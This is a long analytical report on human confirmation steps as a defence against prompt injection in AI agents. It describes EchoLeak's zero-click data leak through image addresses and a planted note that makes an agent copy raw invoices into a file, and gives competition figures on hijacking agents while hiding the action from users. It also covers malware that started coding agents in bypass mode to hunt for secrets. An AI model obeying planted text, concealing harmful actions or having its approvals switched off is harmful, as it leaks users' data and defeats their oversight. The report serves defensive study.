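Asking a person to confirm the last stage of an attack only helps if that stage looks like an action. It didn't in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker sends an employee an email containing disguised instructions, but the employee never has to open the email. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions lead Copilot to include an outside image in its answer. When the program displaying the answer loads the image, it sends out confidential details in the image's web address, as in the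 attack on Ramp's spreadsheet agent. The employee sees what looks like a broken image.

This is a zero-click attack: it succeeds without the victim approving or opening anything. Brodt and colleagues count four stages in it, none of which required a person's approval. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so requiring it to ask before sending one would not have stopped the attack. The data leaked because a program displayed an answer, and hardly anyone would think to require confirmation for that. Microsoft had automatic defences against planted instructions, outside links and images from unapproved addresses, but the researchers bypassed all three.

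Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public knew about it, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's assessment, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none" but marks the attack as automatable, so an attacker could have sent the same email to many companies.

*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, from February 2024, that did need a click. It also began with an email and led Copilot to collect private information. Copilot then put the information into a link, and the attacker received it only if the user clicked. An intermediate version of EchoLeak also needed a click.

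Requiring a click can greatly increase the number of targets an attacker needs. In the phishing experiment mentioned earlier, generic emails fooled 16% of recipients. If the invoice attack needed a click and users clicked at the same rate, the attacker would have to reach about 28,600 firms to break even, up from 4,080. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people have more reason to trust a link in their own assistant's answer than one in a stranger's email.

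But a click is a poor substitute for a confirmation step. The user in the 2024 attack saw a link but not the data hidden in it. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a 2026 attack on Copilot that began with a click on a link to a real microsoft.com address. The user had no warning that they were handing over emails and files.

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database weigh such a click differently when scoring a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It gave SearchLeak 6.5, and Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft cited the click as a mitigating factor. The National Vulnerability Database gave both flaws 7.5 and classified SearchLeak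 as needing no user interaction.

A product can also ask for approval too late to prevent an attack. Brodt and colleagues' catalogue includes an attack on Notion AI, a writing assistant that saved its edits before the user had approved them, so data could escape while the approval prompt was still on the screen.

### When every action is permitted

Even if the question appears in time and describes the action accurately, the person may have no way of knowing that the action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice assistant. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. A note planted in one of the files leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the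 auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because of what went into the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a "cumulative authorization failure". They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone.

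More vigilance helps very little here. A bookkeeper who reads every word of the approval box will approve the request, because every word of it is fine. Asking more often doesn't help much either. If the agent had asked before reading the invoices and again before writing the file, the bookkeeper would have seen two more reasonable requests. The attack also doesn't need an unfamiliar address, which was the best clue in the original invoice attack. (The attacker does have to want the auditor to have the data, or be able to read the auditor's mail, which rules out most thieves. But the same trick works with a shared folder that outsiders can open.)

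An approver needs the history to catch this, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps it. The monitor records the agent's tool calls rather than relying on the agent's account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor marks it as derived from everything the agent read to produce it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. Before a consequential action, the monitor checks the file's sources against the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

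In tests, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of earlier steps. It did better on local violations, detecting 38 of 40. These figures are for software, but a person who sees only the pending action also lacks the record of earlier steps. In the researchers' user study, people approved fewer forbidden requests when they could see the history.

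Blocking whatever the monitor flagged or could not judge reduced one test agent's harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The number of harmless jobs it completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 of 120. But the monitor needs a complete record. With part of the record missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and data in real companies passes through many tools that keep no such record.

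### Is the end of the chain a good place to ask?

In a Lawfare article also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models. They argue that defenders should assume attackers will gain initial access and should break the chain later, for instance by preventing persistence and restricting what an agent may do.

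A confirmation step fits this advice well in one respect, because it doesn't depend on recognising the planted text. Attackers therefore can't defeat it just by finding a new wording that fools the model. Brodt and colleagues rate it as needing little maintenance for a similar reason, whereas filters for planted text need updating as attacks change. They also say that human error keeps a confirmation step from preventing attacks outright. Their rating covers engineers' work but not the user's attention, which approval fatigue reduces.

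The kill chain idea sounds most promising when every stage has a defence. If a four-stage attack faced an independent approver at each stage, and each approver caught only 13.6% of harmful requests, the attack would succeed 56% of the time. If each caught 75.8%, it would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Current agents fall far short of this because they mostly ask for approval at the end, and extra questions earlier on would concern searches and downloads that look like ordinary work. In practice, much therefore depends on how well one person judges one request.

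By the time a person is asked, the rest of the attack has already worked. Hutchins and colleagues write that defenders who catch any intruder in the last phase can assume that every earlier phase succeeded. They urge defenders to study failed intrusions as thoroughly as successful ones, so that they can block the next attempt at an earlier phase. When a bookkeeper clicks "deny", the software could trace the request back to the invoice and keep the agent from reading that invoice again.

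A company can also block the last stage without relying on a person, by removing the tool the attack needs. An invoice assistant with no email tool can't email the ledger, but it also can't send the auditor the totals. Brodt and colleagues found that every defence strong enough to prevent an attack outright made the application significantly less useful. A confirmation step is attractive largely because it lets the agent keep the tool.

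## What does it cost to attack an agent, and are attackers doing it?

The numbers for the invoice attacker have so far been invented: $2,000 of preparation, a note that works on 1% of agents, and one cent for each extra target. Researchers have measured real values for some of these. Attackers' earnings are much harder to find out, and many of the injections people have found in the wild look like pranks.

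### A public competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary job to do, and the contestant wrote one piece of the outside content the agent would read. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's order system, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it worked on a computer screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asked for any urgent emails, and the contestant controlled the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. The contestant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

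An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Concealment matters to a thief because one victim who notices can end a whole campaign. Without a confirmation step, the victim of a successful attack would have had nothing to notice. A thief who doesn't mind discovery has better odds. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official attack success rate of 8.5%.

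Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with tools, 3.13% against agents operating a screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Success rates varied more between models than between these types of agent. Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and replayed them on the others.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
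|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the competition | 16% |

Customers can't assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. Across all the models tested, the link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant. Resistance depended more on which company trained the model.

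Whether an attack transferred to other models depended on which model it had originally succeeded against. The 44 replayed attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is a shared failure, meaning a weakness that is the same for every user, so one working attack works on all of them. It also keeps the cost per target low, because the attacker can develop the attack once, against a model that anyone can rent.

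These models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor in the replays, though still far worse than Opus 4.5. But the replays used old attacks, none of them written to beat Gemini 3 Pro.

### Putting the rates into the formula

The 0.5% and 8.5% success rates mostly reflect how much searching an attacker must do to find an injection that works. That search belongs in the fixed cost, F, rather than in p, the chance that the injection works. The rates count every attempt by contestants of mixed skill, including rough drafts and bad ideas, whereas a thief would send only an injection that had already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had already beaten, they worked again at least half the time.

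The rates also err in the other direction, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone who sends an invoice to a stranger's firm has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

The table below changes only p in the invoice example and keeps the other values ($2,000 to prepare, $50 per success, one cent per target).

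| Chance that the injection works (p) | Break-even targets, no confirmation step | Break-even targets, 75.8% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (average attempt on Claude Opus 4.5) | about 8,330 | about 39,600 |
| 1% (the original example) | about 4,080 | about 18,000 |
| 8.5% (average attempt on Gemini 2.5 Pro) | about 470 | about 1,960 |
| 50% (tested attack, same situation) | about 80 | about 330 |

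The last row overstates the attacker's advantage, since no two firms have the same mailbox, but it shows how much a confirmation step's effectiveness depends on the model behind it. An alert approver multiplies the number of targets by four or five in every row, but four times 80 is still only 320 firms. At a p of 50%, the approver would have to catch 99.96% of requests to make the attack unprofitable at every scale.

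The competition also suggests that an attacker who keeps trying will keep finding attacks. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts but still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### What it costs to produce a working attack

Dividing the $40,000 in prize money by the number of attempts gives a crude price for human labour of about 15 cents per attempt. At that price, one successful attack costs about $1.70 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $30 against Claude Opus 4.5. Professionals might charge more, since contestants also compete for fun and reputation. The automated attacks in the *SecPO* experiments cost a similar amount per success.

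Software can now do most of this searching. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI model writes injections, gets feedback on whether each one worked, and keeps notes to reuse against other models. They trained it on half of the competition's scenarios and tested it on the other 21, with up to ten tries at each.

At least one of the ten tries worked in 81.0% of the 21 test scenarios against GPT-4o-mini, 76.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.9% against GPT-5.1, 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8% (one scenario) against Claude Opus 4.5.

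Wang, Yin and colleagues report that their system's first attempt against Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for human contestants. This comparison overstates the system's advantage, because the human figure includes all the contestants' failed drafts and the system had been trained against Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.1 result is more worrying, because the system had never been trained against that model. In a separate test on 30 office, banking and travel tasks, attacks on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded within ten tries 93.3% of the time.

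Training cost about $20 in fees for querying the target models. That excludes the attacking model, which ran on a Claude Code subscription. At ordinary prices, that usage would have added about $127, for a total of roughly $147. If $147 replaces the $2,000 in the original invoice example, the attacker breaks even at 300 targets instead of 4,080, or at about 1,320 instead of 18,000 with the 75.8% approver. A real thief would also have to pay for believable invoices and a way to collect the money, so $147 is only part of F. A lower F lets an attacker profit from smaller groups of users, but it doesn't change the catch rate at which an attack loses money at every scale.

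Companies can easily underestimate p by testing their agents against a fixed list of known attacks. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of fixed attacks succeeded, but software that adjusted its attacks to the assistant's responses succeeded 96.7% of the time.

In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the attack took little skill. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should have sent nothing. An agent built on the open model Llama 3.3 sent a reply 54.0% of the time when an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission, and 49.8% of the time when the email only mentioned that a reply would be fine. A version of the same model trained to resist injections replied more often, 88.2% and 85.1% of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught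 the model to resist text that looks like an injection, and these emails looked like office correspondence. An unwanted reply does little damage, but the same weakness would help someone who wanted the ledger.

### Moving $16,000 to make $10

An attacker can manipulate an agent that trades on news by posting false stories, without using prompt injection. In the *Fake News, Real Crashes* experiments, fabricated news changed the agent's trade in 62% of trials, while conventional prompt injections did so in 14%. A fake story costs less than a cent to generate and almost nothing to post. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, but a selection of the strongest attacks also changed GPT-5's decision in 45% of tests.

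Yet the attacker's estimated gain is only about $10 for each agent that places $16,000 of orders. The $16,000 buys shares that the victim owns, so the attacker can profit only from the small price movement the orders cause, which the researchers put at $5 to $20 for a thinly traded stock and less for a large company. To collect it, an attacker needs money to invest, a brokerage account and software fast enough to trade ahead of the agents. The attacker in the study has none of these, so the $10 would go to somebody who has them.

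If each agent that follows the false story brings in $10, the attacker would need 200 of them to bring in $2,000. Nobody has published how many agents read the same feed. The attacker would also need a new post for each stock, because a story about one company changed trades in another company's stock only 7% of the time.

An attack doesn't necessarily lose the victim money, either. When the researchers replayed two months of real prices and repeatedly pushed the agent into buying, its account ended up an average of $1,309 ahead of an unattacked one, mostly because one of the six stocks rose sharply. But the agent had also taken on risks that its owner never chose.

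A confirmation step would describe the trade accurately, so to stop the attack the owner would have to doubt the news behind it. Some owners would look for the story elsewhere before risking $16,000.

### What people have planted on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for injections. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

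Site operators had put 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, and visitors' comments accounted for 1.8%. Most of the people responsible were not trying to steal anything. The most common type of injection was an instruction for any AI reading the page to return random numbers. Many others were meant to stop AI systems from using the site's content, or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. About 1,500, counting some from two further sources, were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

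The attacks didn't work very well. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks and attempts to promote businesses or drive AI agents away. A few pages were written to steal data, and some to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read them. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and that most came from individual site owners running experiments or pranks. It saw few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

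The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the increase is hard to interpret without the number of pages. It could be a few dozen extra pages.

Both searches would miss the invoice attack. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and Google began with a similar list. The note about the auditors contains no such phrase, and it sits in a private mailbox, which a web archive doesn't include. The searches are good evidence that crude injections on public pages are rare and mostly harmless, but we can't learn much from them about more careful attacks.

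*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a clearer case of criminal intent. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported injection aimed at AI ad review.

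The scammer's target was an automated approver. If a person had reviewed the advertisement, the hidden text would have been useless. Unit 42 also found pages that tried to make agents carry out unauthorised payments, so some attackers are clearly after money. But it knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on ad review had worked against a system in use. It grades injections by what they try to do, because defenders have little view of which ones succeed. (Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these attacks.)

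### The Nx compromise

The attack on Nx caused known harm. Nx is a free tool that programmers use to build software, and CyberInsider put its downloads at 4.6 million a week. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the company's own account, attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's automated build process on August 26, 2025, and stole the credential used to publish new versions. They then published malicious versions for four hours.

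Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran a hidden program. Wiz's *s1ngularity*, an early report by a cloud security company, lists the program's targets as cryptocurrency wallets, passwords for code-sharing services, and the keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. The program uploaded what it found to public pages in the victims' accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

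The malware also used coding agents already installed on the victims' computers, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, to help search for secrets. Coding agents normally ask before running many commands, which could have alerted the victims. CyberInsider reports that the malware started the agents with options that turn those questions off, which put them in a bypass mode, where an agent acts without asking a person or an automated approver.

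The attackers, not the victims, turned off the confirmation steps. They could do this because any program running under a user's account could start the agent in bypass mode. A confirmation step that software can turn off gives some protection against planted text but very little against malware already on the machine. A company could prevent this by letting only an administrator enable bypass mode.

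The attackers' own program gave the agents their instructions, so this wasn't an indirect prompt injection. Malware can search a disk without AI, but its author has to anticipate where each victim keeps secrets, whereas an agent can find them as it searches. Using an agent therefore lowers the fixed cost in the profit formula, and the victim's subscription pays for the model.

GitHub disabled the known pages on the morning of August 27, but the stolen credentials still worked for some accounts. Attackers used those credentials to make at least 6,700 private repositories public, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, an entry in a catalogue of software compromises. The repositories contained source code, company settings and more credentials. The financial loss is unclear. The agents' share of the damage is also unclear because the malware collected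 secrets in conventional ways too.

Nx responded partly by adding a confirmation step of its own. A person now has to approve every release.

### Attackers with agents of their own

Criminals can also save labour by using agents themselves. Google says they have begun automating their operations this way, which lowers the cost of an attack. Anthropic has tried to map how people misuse AI in hacking by summarising each account's activity and matching it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It counted 13,873 actions that used 482 techniques and covered all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics, which run from researching a target to doing the damage. These counts show that attackers use AI at every stage, but they don't measure how many hours it saves.

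The injection generator that Wang, Yin and colleagues built gives a better idea of how much human work an attack takes. A person chooses the target model and the test scenarios. Separate agents then pick an approach, write each attempt, study the failures and update the shared notes without needing human approval.

Attackers can adopt full automation as soon as it works some of the time, because a mistake by an attacker's agent usually means only one more failed attempt, which costs a few cents. Their targets have reason to keep confirmation steps until automation works nearly always, since a mistake by the bookkeeper's agent, for example, may lose the firm its ledger.

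### Why are there so few known losses?

The two accounts below do not show a steady stream of thefts, even though these attacks are cheap and often work in tests. Unit 42 describes the injections found before its own study as mostly low-impact or anecdotal, such as instructions hidden in CVs for an AI recruiter to hire the candidate. Microsoft saw no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers.

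One explanation for the low losses is that thieves have had few good targets. Google suggests that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. Most widely used agents also paused at some point for a person's approval. To the extent that this explains the low losses, they are a poor argument for removing confirmation steps, because those steps were in place at the time. Removing them would give thieves more unattended agents to rob, even if their methods didn't improve.

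Thieves may also have had easier options. The Nx attackers got their program onto programmers' computers through an ordinary flaw in a build process, so they didn't need to trick an agent with planted text. Criminals passed up the attack on European payment cards because easier attacks were available. Thieves would have more reason to target agents if companies fixed the easier flaws or if agents got access to more money.

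Some losses probably go unreported too. The contestants who attacked the 13 models showed thousands of times that an agent can do something harmful and then give its user a normal-looking reply. A firm whose ledger leaked this way might never find out, or might do so months later and blame a stolen password. Even an investigator who suspected the agent would have to find the paragraph that carried the attack among everything the agent had read.

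Thieves probably don't often get agents to pay them yet, since banks would likely have noticed by now. A bookkeeper who finds that $5,000 has gone to an unknown account will ask why, whatever the agent said at the time, and the bank will have a record of the payment. Stolen data is easier to overlook because the owner still has the original, so there's much less reason to be confident that data theft is uncommon.

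## How often do people catch a harmful request?

The invoice example uses two catch rates, 13.6% and 75.8%, both from experiments published in 2026. In the experiment with the lower rate, participants were doing coding work and saw one dangerous request among many routine ones. In the experiment with the higher rate, participants only judged requests, half of which were harmful.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

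Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the commands an agent asked to run. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command could not run because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

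Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It's less clear how well the figure applies to other people. Anthropic published it in an article announcing that the automated approver would become the default in Claude Code, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome a poor human result. Anthropic also chose the commands, which the article doesn't list.

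The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by approving a bad command in a test environment, and they finished sooner. A bookkeeper who approves a harmful request involving the ledger may lose a client or a job. Real users may therefore do better than 13.6%.

On the other hand, the commands were not designed to deceive, and a plainly destructive command should be easier to spot than an email to "the auditors" during a reconciliation. Real attacks may therefore get past people more often than these commands did. We can't tell from the experiment which of the two effects is larger.

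The article also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and a catch rate is hard to interpret without that. Claude Code's real users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may be due to differences between testers rather than tiredness. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who had answered 50 may have been less careful from the start.

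The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% makes little difference to the invoice attacker, who breaks even at about 4,940 firms with the higher rate and about 4,300 with the lower. With no confirmation step, the break-even number is 4,080.

### Showing people more

The 75.8% comes from Hossain and colleagues, who also built the monitor that tracks where a file's contents came from. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each one 12 requests from an agent working with email, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, with different screens for each group, and made 960 decisions in total.

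| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Catch rate (d) | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description, as in an ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
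| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

When the screen showed the most information rather than the least, people refused 31 percentage points more of the harmful requests and six points more of the harmless ones, so little of the improvement came from people becoming suspicious of everything. In the invoice example, the same change raises the break-even number from about 7,550 firms to about 18,000.

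Most of the gain came from adding facts. The summary then combined those facts in a sentence or two, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether the user had forbidden this.

It is unclear whether the summary itself helped. People who saw it approved 29 of 120 harmful requests, while people who had only the log approved 39 of 120. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30 requests. The summary saved about five seconds per decision.

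The summaries in this experiment were also always correct. A real product would need software to generate them, and when that software misses something, the person reads a reassuring summary of a harmful action.

The larger doubt is about the mix of requests. Someone who has seen two bad requests out of four will look hard at the fifth. A real user might see one bad request in thousands, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may then become the main danger.

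People would probably relax if harmful requests were rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a bookkeeper with the best screen keeps refusing at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 requests, the bookkeeper refuses about 142 harmless ones and, on average, 0.76 harmful ones, so only about one refusal in 190 stops an attack. Few people would keep refusing a seventh of their assistant's legitimate requests when so few refusals stop an attack, and anyone who refuses less often will probably miss more attacks.

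*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also used a high share of bad requests and got a similar result. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused the actions that overreached 59.7% of the time.

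Yan's study had no attacker, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The refusal rate for the six actions other than the phone call was 68%.

People caught between 45% and 76% of bad requests when at least a third of the requests were bad, and 13.6% when a long session contained just one. Rarity probably explains part of that gap, but the studies differ in too many other ways to say how much. For example, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no other work to do, while Anthropic's testers had work they wanted to get back to.

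### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

Companies can measure how often users click "approve" far more easily than how often users catch an attack. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. These approval rates are compatible with almost any catch rate, so they don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, although people often cite them as proof.

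Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, and f the share of harmless requests that a person refuses anyway. Then

approval rate = 1 − hd − (1 − h)f

When h, the share of requests that are harmful, is tiny, the approval rate barely depends on d, the share of harmful requests a person catches. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a person refuses 3% of the harmless ones, the approval rate is 96.9% for someone who catches every attack and 97.0% for someone who catches none. If 3% of requests were harmful, someone who refused only those would also have an approval rate of 97%.

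The rise from 93% to 97% is a little more informative, since it means the refusal rate fell by more than half in about five months. Tired users could explain the drop, but so could a better agent that proposed fewer bad commands, or a change in who still saw the prompts after the most impatient or most cautious users switched to another mode.

Anthropic reports one comparison that does suggest users are inattentive when approving single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work but only 3% of single commands, so they evidently do read some requests and object to them. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and people tend to have opinions about it.

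But that 39% isn't a catch rate either. The agent usually writes the plan before it reads any planted text, so most people who reject a plan presumably just want the work done differently.

Another possibility is that people skim the routine prompts and save their attention for the rest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about this. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges.

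If people really do this, a 97% approval rate could be consistent with quite sensible behaviour. But these are self-reports, and people who skim may not know what they have missed. Sorting prompts by type also helps an attacker who can choose the type. For example, an attacker can steal a ledger by having the agent email it as a spreadsheet, which doesn't delete anything or ask for new privileges.

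Sometimes careful reading wouldn't help, because the confirmation prompt doesn't contain the relevant fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that an uninformative prompt contributed to the damage in 31 of them. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py". Programmers often run commands like this, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

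### Approval fatigue

Few people dispute that attention falls after many routine requests. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues about having to click something every ten seconds, and 33.6% of their survey respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. It is harder to establish how much this reduces protection.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect over months. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The other reviews were comments without a verdict, which is why the approval rates are so much lower than Claude Code's. Comments on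 particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

These reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the code may have been getting better. The agents received updates during the seven months of the study, and an equally attentive reviewer should approve more code and find less to comment on as the code improves. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, and they say they can't rule out that it improved.

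There is some evidence against the explanation that approvals rose because the agents improved. A person's approvals rose with the number of reviews that person had done, and hardly at all with the date. If better agents were the cause, approvals should have risen for new and experienced reviewers alike. The typical change under review also stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't just getting easier work.

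Yu and colleagues also point to code written by people in the same projects, where approvals fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Reviewers clearly weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But this comparison can't separate reviewers' habits from the quality of the code, since approval rates would also have diverged if agents had improved and human programmers hadn't.

Habit seems the likelier explanation for at least part of the rise, although 28% of the reviewers became less approving, compared with 52% who became more so. The data also don't identify which changes were harmful, so the higher approval rate has the same weakness as Claude Code's 97%.

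In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks each to complete with a coding agent. They planted a defect in the agent's code in four of the tasks. Two of these defects were hidden, meaning that they passed the automatic checks, and the other two made the checks fail. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. These were ordinary bugs, so a programmer who misses one might still notice an attempt to steal a password.

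The programmers usually did not realize they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect.

A visible failure seemed to make programmers more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Eleven cases are very few, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%), so the result needs repeating with more people. If it is confirmed, a company that uses fake attacks to train its staff would have to send them often.

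Feedback may have helped more. Halfway through, the researchers showed the programmers how their first three solutions had actually performed. The programmers caught 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it, though practice could account for some of the improvement. A bookkeeper who approves a theft doesn't get this kind of feedback.

In Yan's study, people who saw fewer prompts did not appear to answer each one more carefully. One group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to approve everything.

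The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people in the first group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Of the 35 people in this group, 17 approved at least one action they had earlier said the agent should never take. The session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to tire anyone much, so people might still catch a larger share of harmful requests in a working day with fewer prompts than in one with hundreds.

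None of these studies tested whether people also tire of a good prompt. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. If their 75.8% catch rate fell over a long day in the same proportion as the rate for Anthropic's testers, it would end up at about 22%, and the invoice attacker would break even at about 5,300 firms instead of 18,000. An attacker could try to exploit this fatigue by using the note to instruct the agent to finish the routine work before it sends the email.

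### Noticing a hijacked agent

A person might also notice that something is wrong with the agent itself, even without a request on the screen. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people, who each did three everyday or professional tasks with an assistant the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV led the assistant to recommend the wrong candidate. In another, a malicious email made it send private information in an automatic reply and then delete the evidence.

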